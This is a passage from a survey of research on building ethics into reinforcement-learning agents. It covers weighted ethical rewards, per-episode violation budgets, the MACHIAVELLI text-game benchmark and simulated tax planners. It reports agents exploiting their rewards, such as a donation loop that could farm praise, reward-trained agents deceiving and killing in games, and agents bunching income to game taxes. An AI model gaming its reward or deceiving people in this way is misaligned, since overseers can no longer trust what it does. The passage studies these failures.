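| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | $4.67 - 10w$ | Below 0.24 |
| Hit nobody, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | $2.27$ | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | $0.59 + 2.4w$ | Above 0.7 |

The policy of using the bin has the highest ethical return. It beats the policy of throwing the rubbish at the other agent when the weight on the ethical reward is above 4.08/12.4, or 0.33. It beats the policy that merely hits nobody when the weight is above 1.68/2.4, or 0.7. These two policies tie at exactly 0.7, so the designers set the weight to 0.71. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning on the resulting reward learned to take the rubbish to the bin on its way.

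By the formula from the first section, this good behaviour reduces the individual return by 87%, from 4.67 to 0.59. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the figures in the table match a discount factor of 0.7 and arrivals on the fourth, fifth and sixth steps, so the civil agent arrives only two steps later than the uncivil one.

### Where the ethical reward comes from

The theorem takes the ethical reward as given. A 2022 extension of the method derives that reward from a stated moral value, which consists of a set of norms and a score between −1 and 1 for each action. A norm prohibits, permits or requires an action. The agent loses 1 for each norm it breaks and earns the score of any praiseworthy act. Acts that are blameworthy but permitted don't change the ethical reward.

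The only civility norm prohibits hitting somebody with rubbish, and using the bin scores 1. These rewards are a tenth the size of the original ones, and the required weight is ten times as large, at 7. The agent settled on the civil policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

Someone still has to write down the norms and scores. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to avoid this by learning from records of ordinary human behaviour. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they happen to be doing, so the records need not show anyone performing the agent's task. From them the method estimates $P_H(a \mid s)$, the probability that a person in state $s$ would take action $a$, and compares it with the agent's own probability $P_Q(a \mid s)$. It then adds the following to the reward:

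$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } P_Q > P_H \text{ and } P_H < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } P_Q < P_H \text{ and } P_H > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D$ measures how much the agent's action probabilities in that state differ from people's. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent receives a penalty for actions people almost never take and a bonus for actions they nearly always take.

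In one test, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. There are 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying, and none of them affect the task reward. The robot has 48,620 shortest routes to choose from, so it can take the babies into account without taking longer. With ethics shaping, it stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones. It even comforted more than the simulated people did, because it planned its route ahead. In a driving test with ethics shaping, the car hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions. In another, the car rescued many more elderly people stranded in traffic but earned slightly less reward.

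The "people" in all three tests were random walkers that Wu and Lin programmed to follow ethical rules, so the results show that the agent can learn rules from behaviour that reliably follows them. Real people are less reliable, and if most drivers exceed the speed limit, the method will reward speeding. The method also has no guarantee, since the designer chooses $c_n$ and $c_p$ by trial and error.

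Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, instead relies on formal rules. Before each reward, a theorem prover checks whether the rules forbid the action in the current situation, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if they do. This allows abstract rules with exceptions. In a version of the video game Pac-Man, the player has a duty to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives from these rules that eating blue ghosts is forbidden, although each one is worth 200 points. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the trained agent ate them again.

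The size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical, because doubling it doubles every policy's $V_N$ and leaves their order unchanged. The 2021 theorem then guarantees that some weight makes the ethical-optimal policy the best one. The table shows results from 1,000 test games on a small board with one ghost, after 9,000 games of training. The filter is an earlier tool that blocks forbidden actions during play.

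| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained with the penalty | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with the penalty, with filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The penalty cut the number of ghosts eaten by 83%, to 143. With the filter on, the same agent ate only one in 1,000 games, so it could have avoided nearly all of them. The theorem describes optimal policies, and this agent had evidently not learned one. Using the filter without the penalty enforced the rule but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had never learned to plan around the blocked actions. It therefore makes sense to use both the penalty and the filter where a violation would be serious.

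### Apples and a donation box

With several agents, which policy brings an agent the most reward can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, look for a weight at which each agent's ethical policy is its best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a combination of policies a dominant equilibrium.

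The method first works out the best ethical policy for each agent. It then holds all agents but one to these policies, calculates the weight the remaining agent needs, and repeats this for each agent. It gives every agent the largest of these weights. This works only if an agent needs the strongest incentive when the others are already behaving well, as when one passer-by is enough to save a child from a pond. If a good result required everybody to join in, the calculated weight might be too small.

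In the test, two agents gather apples on a small grid, and each needs ten to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the faster agent always gets it. There is also a donation box. An agent loses 1 on each step that it has fewer than ten apples, gains 1 for each apple it gathers and loses 1 for each apple it gives away. The ethical reward, which represents beneficence, subtracts 1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough apples and adds 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room.

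With room for five apples in the box, the slower agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the faster one 1.6, so both get 2.6. The immediate payoff from a donation is then $0.7 \times 2.6 - 1 = 0.82$, where it would otherwise be −1. For boxes that hold one and 15 apples, the weights are 2.2 and 1.9. The agents trained separately with Q-learning, and the table gives averages over 50 runs of 400 steps:

| Environment | Slower agent's apples | Faster agent's apples | Apples left in box | Runs in which both survive |
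|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Box for 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Box for 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Box for 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% |

The faster agent learned to gather ten apples for itself and then donate, and the slower one learned to take from the box until it had enough.

Even with the smallest box, the slower agent survived every time, and the two agents together held 43 apples, the same as without the box. The largest box produced the most equal result, with a Gini coefficient of 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the smallest and 0.6 without ethical rewards. But it did so mainly by storing 15 apples that nobody used, since agents were rewarded for donating whether or not anybody needed the apples. The agents' combined holdings fell by 37%, and the slower agent ended up with fewer apples than it had with the smallest box.

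To calculate the weight, a designer needs a model of the environment and has to work out the ethical policy. The designer could install that policy directly, or give the agents an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first, but may not control which algorithm other people's agents use in a shared environment. The weighted reward works for any agent that learns to maximise its reward. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried an algorithm that put the ethical reward first, both agents survived, though the faster one ended up with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. The slower agent died when the agents used the same algorithm with their individual reward first.

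### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee's value depends on how well the ethical reward is designed. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design, because agents will pursue a wrong or malicious ethical reward just as they would a good one.

They state that a donation bonus of 2.34 in their game would have led to the same behaviour as 0.7, but under the game's rules it would not. An agent with plenty of apples could take one from a full box, pay the penalty of 1, and donate it back on the next step. At the game's discount factor of 0.8, the bonus would be worth 1.87 when the agent takes the apple, so the ethical reward would favour repeating this forever. A larger weight on that reward would strengthen the incentive. The theorem requires a single policy that is best on both norms and praise, and no such policy exists here because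 an agent can always earn more praise by breaking the norm. A bonus of 0.7 is too small to make this worthwhile. Weighting the penalty more than 1.87 times as heavily as the bonus would also remove the incentive.

Another objection is that ethics always takes priority, however small the ethical stakes. If a robot could earn a bonus of 0.1 by abandoning a task worth 100, the method would require a weight above 1,000, and the robot would abandon the task. This is especially odd because the 2022 extension includes the bonus to make room for supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. An ethical policy has to collect as much of the bonus as possible, which in effect turns these acts into duties. In the civility game, for example, an agent that hits nobody but ignores the bin counts as unethical.

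A defender of absolute priority can reply that it is right for prohibitions such as theft, and that the designer decides what else to include. Without the bonus for using the bin, any policy that hits nobody would be ethical-optimal, and any weight above 0.24 would ensure that the agent hits nobody.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to using rewards for moral guidance at all. Training on rewards treats morality as producing the best consequences, and philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can take that form. Rewards also settle moral conflicts without anyone deciding how to settle them. In Dargasz's example, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge while someone is drowning in the river below. The robot can reach the drowning person in time only if it risks pushing someone else off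 the bridge.

Suppose that pushing somebody in carries a penalty of 10, each rescue earns 10, and attempting a rescue always pushes in someone who cannot be saved. With one person drowning, acting and waiting earn the same ethical reward. With two, acting earns more. Increasing the weight on the ethical reward doesn't change this, because it multiplies both the penalty and the reward for rescues. The theorem doesn't apply, since no policy both avoids the push and makes every possible rescue. The 2022 extension excludes such dilemmas by assuming that a moral value contains no contradictory norms.

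Dargasz proposes an agent that reasons from morally relevant facts. "Someone is drowning" is a reason to attempt a rescue, "someone is on the bridge" is a reason not to push, and a priority between the two settles conflicts. The agent learns its reasons and priorities from a human judge who corrects it case by case. It should then behave the same way whenever the morally relevant facts are the same, and people can inspect the reasons for what it did. The method depends on the judge's corrections being sound. A fixed priority could also be too crude, because the right choice may depend on how likely the push is and how many people are drowning.

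Neufeld's method gives defenders of rewards a partial answer, because it can rank rules explicitly. If a rule about saving a dying child outranks the speed limit, a driver who speeds to the hospital receives no penalty. The method also penalises the forbidden act itself, whatever its consequences. But the agent still adds up penalties, so it would break a rule once to avoid having to break it twice later. The method also cannot recognise the lesser of two wrongs. Suppose a robot must deliver on time and, if it fails, must warn the customer. A late robot receives the same penalty whether or not it sends the warning.

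In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that a good agent needs dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives or partners change. They also argue that a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the measure. They suggest testing agents by changing the incentives after training, and penalising policies that deviate from a model of virtuous behaviour.

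The civility game supports Ghasemi and Crowley's worry about incentives. If the reward for reaching the destination doubled to 40, the weight needed would rise from 0.7 to 1.3. An agent that kept learning with a weight of 0.71 would stop using the bin, though it would still not throw rubbish at anyone. The designer can recalculate the weight or build in a margin, but only after noticing or anticipating the change. Ghasemi and Crowley's alternative is a research agenda without experiments, and their penalty on deviations needs its own weight. They also leave open whether any agent trained by reinforcement learning can avoid reducing its ethics to a single reward.

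## Games in which harmful acts earn points

In the civility game, the designers could compare every relevant policy and calculate the weight that made the ethical one best. This is impossible in games with thousands of situations and many more ways to profit from harm, so researchers train agents in those games and count the harmful acts.

### Text adventures with harm labels

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a collection of 134 of these games. They are text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes in total, and in each scene the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) gives the example of a scene in which the player can shoot an enemy called Sir Percy Renfrew. Eliminating Renfrew is one of the game's rewarded achievements, so an agent that learns only from achievements will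 shoot him.

Labels on each action record the points it earns and three kinds of harm. Ethical violations fall into 13 types, including deception, stealing and killing. Disutility counts the actions that leave other characters worse off. Power measures the agent's physical force, money, social influence and effect on others' well-being.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) summarises the original results. Agents trained only on reward achieved the most but behaved the worst. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, also faced a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and reaching its goals.

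Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the 30 test games. They trained one Q-learning agent per game on reward alone, and another with what Pan and colleagues call an artificial conscience. The conscience is a language model that scores how harmful each action looks. If the score passes a threshold, training lowers the action's estimated value by a fixed amount $\lambda$:

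$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{harm}(s,a) > \text{threshold}]$$

They also steered the finished reward-only agents without retraining them. A classifier estimates which actions involve a particular harm, such as killing, and the agent acts on a mixture of its own probabilities and the classifier's:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

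If the agent would shoot with probability 80% and the classifier gives shooting 10%, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers the probability to 45%.

The table shows points as a percentage of the points available. Violations and power are measured relative to a player who chooses at random. Each steered agent avoids one kind of harm, and its row averages over the different kinds.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
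|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Reward only, steered at $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Reward only, steered at $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The conscience reduced violations almost to the random player's level and lost only 7% of the points. Steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced violations slightly further but lost 47% of the points. Steering works better against the specific harm it targets. Deception, for example, fell to 79% of the random level, compared with 98% under the conscience. The language model, LLaMA 2 7B, was a small one from 2023 that barely outscored random choice, so its lower harm may only reflect weak play.

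Steering an agent away from one harm can push it towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing tended to fall as deception and spying rose, probably because lying is the alternative to violence in many scenes. Steering can also undo earlier training. When they steered the agents with a conscience towards worse behaviour, deception, killing and intended harm came close to the levels of the reward-only agents.

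Newer language models play text adventures far better, and some do so with much less harm than others. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 adventures from the 1980s and measured harm by adding up the severity of every harmful act over at most 500 steps. With the games' official hints available, Grok 4 and o3 made about equal progress, 61% and 60%, but their harm scores were 31.4 and 17.2. Hints doubled o3's progress and slightly lowered its harm score, but both progress and harm rose for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody had trained these models to earn points in the games, so the results show little about what such training would do.

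More capable models do not reliably behave better. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared chat models' ethics scores with their scores on general tests. Moral knowledge was strongly correlated with ability (82%). MACHIAVELLI scores did not improve with ability (the correlations were between −46% and −53%) and differed little between models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index from late 2025 whose six tests include MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score. Gemini 3 Pro led most tests of general ability at the time but came ninth on that index.

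The MACHIAVELLI figures are averages over repeated games. An agent that kills one character in every game gets the same average as one that kills ten characters in a tenth of its games and nobody in the rest.

### Three dilemmas and four designs

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, study how violations are spread across episodes. They use Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, develops better tools and explores randomly generated levels. They added three dilemmas, and each agent trains on one of them:

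- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants to eat instead.
- In Sustainability, wood is valuable, but each unit beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature is a violation if it was more than five tiles away.

An agent trained only on the game's reward killed a harmless animal in 95% of No Killing episodes and took about five too many units of wood in each Sustainability episode.

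Every violation carries an ethical penalty of 10, and the four designs use it differently:

- Penalty with termination subtracts it from the game reward. One version also ends the episode at the first violation, another ends it at the fourth, and a third lets it continue.
- Linear weighting multiplies the penalty by a fixed weight between 0.1 and 10.
- The Lagrangian constraint limits the average number of violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and adjusts the penalty weight during training.
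- The per-episode budget credits the game reward only while the number of violations in that episode stays within a limit.

### How the budget works

Let $R$ be the game reward from an episode, $v$ the number of violations in it and $k$ the number allowed. The utility of the episode is

$$u(R,v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - \rho v, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ acts as a gate, close to 1 while the agent is within its violation budget and close to 0 once it goes over. The penalty $\rho$ applies to every violation. The strict version allows no violations and has a penalty of 10, while the others allow one, two or four and have a penalty of 1.

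For an episode with a game reward of 34 and a budget of one kill, the utility is:

| Kills | Share of game reward credited | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.0 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 32.9 |
| 2 | 0.2% | −1.9 |
| 3 | 0% | −3.0 |

A kill earns about 2.5 points in the game, so an agent that receives a penalty of 1 for it still has a reason to use its budget. A second kill removes nearly all of the episode's reward. No linear weighting can express this preference, because it subtracts the same amount for every kill. Once over budget, an agent can gain almost nothing more in that episode, but each further kill still adds a penalty of 1.

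At each step, Singh and colleagues reward the agent with the change in utility, as Kim and colleagues do for welfare functions:

$$r_t = u(R_t, v_t) - u(R_{t-1}, v_{t-1})$$

Here $R_t$ and $v_t$ are the running totals after step $t$. Suppose an agent has collected 20 points and killed once, so its utility is 18.95. A second kill earns it 2.5 points but lowers its utility to −1.94, so the reward for that step is −20.9. If it had killed twice near the start, the immediate loss would have been smaller, but it would have lost nearly everything it could have earned afterwards. As in the earlier per-episode methods, the agent also observes the running totals.

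The step rewards add up exactly to the episode's utility only if later rewards are not discounted, but the main experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$. Training without discounting changed the return on No Killing by about 3 points at a similar level of compliance, a large change compared with the differences between designs.

### The same averages from every design

Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three for each setting. They then tested every agent in a version of the game that counts violations without penalising them or ending the episode. They counted every death, because the game itself records only the first kill of each type of creature.

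All four designs lay on one frontier in a plot of mean return against mean violations. The unconstrained agent scored 37.1. Agents that almost never committed a violation scored between 30.9 and 31.9 under every design, so strict compliance reduced the return by about 16%.

Theory predicts a shared frontier. Every point on the best possible frontier of two averages is optimal under some linear weighting, so a more elaborate design can match linear weighting there but not beat it.

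### The worst tenth of episodes

To compare the designs within episodes, Singh and colleagues chose agents with similar returns on No Killing. The worst-decile mean in the table is the average number of violations in the worst 10% of episodes. Each row covers about 2,400 episodes.

| Agent | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Worst-decile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
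| Constraint, average of at most 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weighting, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last two columns are closely related. If 0.4% of all episodes contain two kills, they make up 4% of the worst tenth, and the other episodes in that tenth contain one kill each, so the average is 1.04. With the budget, the agent still kills an animal in roughly half of its episodes.

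Singh and colleagues attribute the budget agent's lighter tail to its objective rather than to the running totals it receives as extra information. As a control, they gave those totals to agents with linear weighting. One of these had a return of 32.5 and a worst-decile mean of 1.12, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary linear agent with a return of 32.9, so the totals alone made little difference. The control would be more convincing if its return matched the budget agent's 34.2.

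The comparison with linear weighting also overstates the budget's advantage. The linear agent had the higher return, which on a shared frontier comes with more violations, and it committed them nearly twice as often per step. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to linear weighting because of that higher return. A straight line between the two ordinary linear agents gives a worst-decile mean of about 1.7 at the budget agent's return, still well above the budget agent's 1.04.

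The budget agent's advantage over the constrained agent is much smaller. If returns are similar in episodes with and without kills, the budget agent averages about 33.5 on its own utility and the constrained agent about 33.4. Singh and colleagues report that the difference in worst-decile means is statistically significant, but they had only three training runs per design.

On Sustainability, where the unconstrained agent gains from several violations per episode, the gap was wider. At a return of about 34.5, the budget agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the constrained agent in 55%. In the worst tenth of their episodes, they averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations, respectively. The budget agent's two figures can both be right only if its runs differed greatly, because a run in which a tenth of episodes had two or more violations would average at least 2 in its worst tenth.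 One run did collapse. The penalty of 1 per violation was also nearly as large as the 1.1 points that a violation earned, so the budget agent had little reason to use its budget.

Higher kill limits did not raise the return on No Killing. With limits of one, two and four kills, the agents scored 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, while their worst-decile means rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that nearly all the temptation lies in the first kill. Incomplete training may partly explain the result. With a limit of four, each of the first four kills carries a penalty of 1, the same as under a linear weight of 0.1 if the game reward has a weight of 1. The linear agent rarely killed more than three animals, so the two agents faced almost the same incentives, yet the linear agent scored 35.3 and the other 33.2.

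### A utility learned from too few violations

Designers who can't write down a utility might try to learn it from examples. Singh and colleagues tested this by collecting episodes from trained agents, using their own ethical rule to judge which of two episodes was better, and fitting a small neural network to those judgements.

On No Killing, an agent trained on the fitted utility scored 31.1, close to the 30.9 from the strict formula. The examples for that game included episodes with up to 11 violations. On Proportional Force, no example contained more than one, so the network had no data on how much worse two or three would be and had to extrapolate. At a game reward of 40, it gave three violations a utility of −21.9 and one violation −26.2, which ranks the worse episode higher. The agent's return was about 1.5 points below that of the agent trained with the written formula, and it was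 no safer. This difference in return is small compared with the variation between runs, but the reversed ranking is a fault regardless of its effect on the return.

Proportional Force was a poor test of the designs. Even the unconstrained agent made a forbidden long-range kill only about once in 70,000 steps, so the rule never restricted it. The rule also depends only on distance, so killing a distant archer who is already shooting counts as a violation. That leaves two useful dilemmas, both in the same game.

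### When the tail stays out of control

Evidence from simulated robots suggests that a per-episode limit will not always work this well. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) also measured the worst tenth of episodes. They tested five standard algorithms, all of which constrain average cost, on three tasks in which a robot must navigate among hazards with a safety budget of 25 per episode.

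In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On the simplest task, one algorithm had an acceptable average cost of 19, but its average over the worst tenth of episodes was 139 and its return was very low.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter designs on that task. One, like the Craftax budget, showed the agent how much of its safety budget was left and replaced the task reward with a penalty once it was gone. Others penalised the least safe episodes directly, or made the agent put safety first in states where a violation might be unavoidable. As the designs became stricter, the return fell towards zero while the worst-decile mean stayed above about 130.

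Several methods kept the worst tenth within budget at a good return in four other tasks, where simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control is possible when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Their main agent was safe in every episode of one running task, with a high typical return, but in only 7% of episodes in one of the navigation tasks.

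That may help explain the results in Craftax, where an agent can grow food instead of killing animals. If killing were the only way to eat, a strict budget might produce agents that starve. The robot evidence is also limited. All the successes were in running tasks and all the failures in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results. Each worst-decile figure is also based on only ten episodes per training run.

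### When an average constraint is enough

An average constraint is enough when good episodes can make up for a bad one. Singh and colleagues give power use, bandwidth and average cost as examples, and recommend the Lagrangian constraint as the simplest good choice when only long-run rates matter. But restraint in later episodes does not make up for killing an animal, because the animal that was killed does not benefit from it.

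A per-episode budget also adds little if the designer wants no violations at all because, as with ethical embedding, an average of zero already requires zero violations in every episode. On No Killing, agents trained with the simple penalty and no termination killed an animal in only about 1% of episodes, and their return was 31.8, slightly above the 30.9 achieved with the strict budget.

The choice matters most when the designer has to tolerate some harm. Allowing one kill per episode reduced the return lost on No Killing from 6.2 points to 2.9. An average limit of 0.5 would permit two kills in a quarter of all episodes. The constrained agent stayed far below that, but on Sustainability a similar agent committed more than one violation in over half of its episodes. A designer who relies on an average constraint therefore needs to check the worst episodes after training.

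## Simulated economies with taxes and redistribution

In most of the cases so far, the trained agent decides directly who gets a loan, a delivery or a green light. A government more often sets rules, and the outcome depends on how people respond. High earners may work less, for example, if the government taxes them to help the poor. Two studies train a planner to set such rules. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) rewards the planner for combining equality with output. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) rewards it for winning votes.

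### Workers and a tax planner

In the AI Economist's main simulator, Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort, and each worker learns to maximise the value of its coins minus its effort. Low-skilled workers learn to gather and sell materials, while high-skilled workers learn to buy materials and build, although nobody programs them to specialise.

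An episode covers ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the same schedule applies to every worker. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner can observe coins, incomes and trades, but not workers' skill.

Taxes can make work not worth the effort. In the settings that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) list in a preprint of the study, building a house takes 2.1 units of effort. For a worker with 100 coins, a payment of 10 more is worth about 3.4 units, so building is worthwhile if the materials are free. At a tax rate of 60%, the worker keeps 4 of the 10 coins and, in a group of four, gets 1.5 back from the shared revenue. Those 5.5 coins are worth only 1.9 units, so the worker stops building.

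Training uses two nested loops, both with PPO. In the inner loop, the workers learn to do as well as they can under the current taxes. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts the taxes to raise its own score, given how the workers respond. Training is unstable because the best behaviour for each side changes whenever the other side learns. Workers who have not yet learned to earn may also stop working altogether under high taxes. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the workers without taxes first, then phase in random taxes before letting the planner optimise. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve.

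### Equality times productivity

The planner's reward is based on the product of equality and productivity:

$$W = \Big(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\Big)\sum_i C_i, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N \sum_i C_i}$$

$C_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has, $N$ is the number of workers and $G$ is the Gini coefficient of inequality. The factor in brackets measures equality, from 0 when one worker has all the coins to 1 when everyone has the same number. At each step the planner receives the change in $W$ as its reward, so $W$ is a welfare function evaluated per episode.

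Suppose four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. The table shows the effect of taking 60 coins from the richest and giving 15 to each of the four:

| Situation | Coins | Equality | Productivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 30, 140 | 0.33 | 200 | 66.7 |
| Tax of 60 | 25, 35, 45, 95 | 0.63 | 200 | 126.7 |
| Tax of 60, and the richest earns 40 less | 25, 35, 45, 55 | 0.79 | 160 | 126.7 |

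The last two scores are equal because the richest worker's coins don't count. Multiplying out the formula gives a weighted sum of the workers' coins, with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from poorest to richest. The reward is close to the generalised Gini function used for traffic lights, but it gives the richest worker zero weight. That worker's output raises the planner's reward only through the tax it yields and the materials the worker buys from others. With two workers, the score is twice what the poorer one has.

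Zheng and colleagues tested a second reward, the sum of the workers' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of that worker's income. The utility of a worker with 20 coins then counts five times as much as that of a worker with 100.

### How the learned taxes performed

They compared the planner with a free market without taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal tax brackets, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula sets the tax rate at each income level:

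$$\tau = \frac{1-g}{1-g+a\,e}$$

Here $g$ is the weight society gives to people above that income, $a$ describes how incomes are distributed around it, and the elasticity $e$ measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes.

In a one-step economy where the formula's assumptions hold, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula. In Gather-Trade-Build it did better than the formula:

| Workers | Gain over Saez, equality times productivity | Gain over Saez, weighted utilities |
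|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

Zheng and colleagues tested six scenarios with different maps and starting positions. The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The planner scored highest on equality times productivity in all six, though in one its lead over the US brackets was not statistically significant.

The Saez formula does worse than the planner because it assumes that workers do not affect one another. When the planner raises the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled worker buys fewer materials and their price falls. The two least skilled workers then earn less, although their incomes are far below that bracket. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With $g = 0.25$ and $a = 1.5$, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 36%, and an elasticity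 of 3 gives 14%. Zheng and colleagues used the best-performing value when they compared the formula with the planner, so a poor estimate of elasticity does not explain why the planner did better.

### Gaming the taxes

High earners learned to shift income between years, although workers could not hide it. In the four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates just above and below that range. A worker could therefore pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next.

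If the tax rate is 60% on the first 160 coins and 20% on anything above, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 192 in total, while one who earns all 320 in a single year pays 128. If the two rates were swapped, bunching the income into one year would raise the bill from 64 to 128. Zheng and colleagues indeed saw no gaming under the US brackets, where rates rise with income. The planner lost more revenue to gaming than the other systems did but still collected the most overall.

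Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real-world use, since the simulation has few workers and no real data, and concede that the learned taxes are hard to explain. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from both studies, notes that the planner's marginal rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for lower earners, which voters would be unlikely to accept. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare function and on which responses the simulation allows. For instance, workers in Gather-Trade-Build cannot evade tax or emigrate, and high rates might do much worse if workers could do either.

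### Votes as the reward

Koster and colleagues let people judge redistribution rules for an investment game. Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, up to 10. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before the redistribution rule divides it among the players.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three poor players have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows:

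| Rule | Shares depend on | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, all are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal shares encourage players to contribute nothing and benefit from what others contribute, and contributions fell over the rounds when people played under this rule. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player ends this round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiments, poor players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the rich player's contributions did not rise.

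Training a planner on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played. The planner then learned to maximise the simulated players' votes. In earlier tests, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they started with, so a simulated player chooses rule A over rule B with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,d}}$$

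where $d$ is the difference between the two rules in that player's total relative payout. If rule A pays 2 coins more, a player who gets 2 coins per round votes for it with probability 80%, and a player who gets 10 does so with probability 57%. The planner can therefore win votes more cheaply from the poor players, who are also in the majority.

The rule it learned divides the fund roughly in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. New groups of people then played for real money under this rule and a rival, and voted on which to use in the final rounds:

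| Rival | Share of votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees | 62% |

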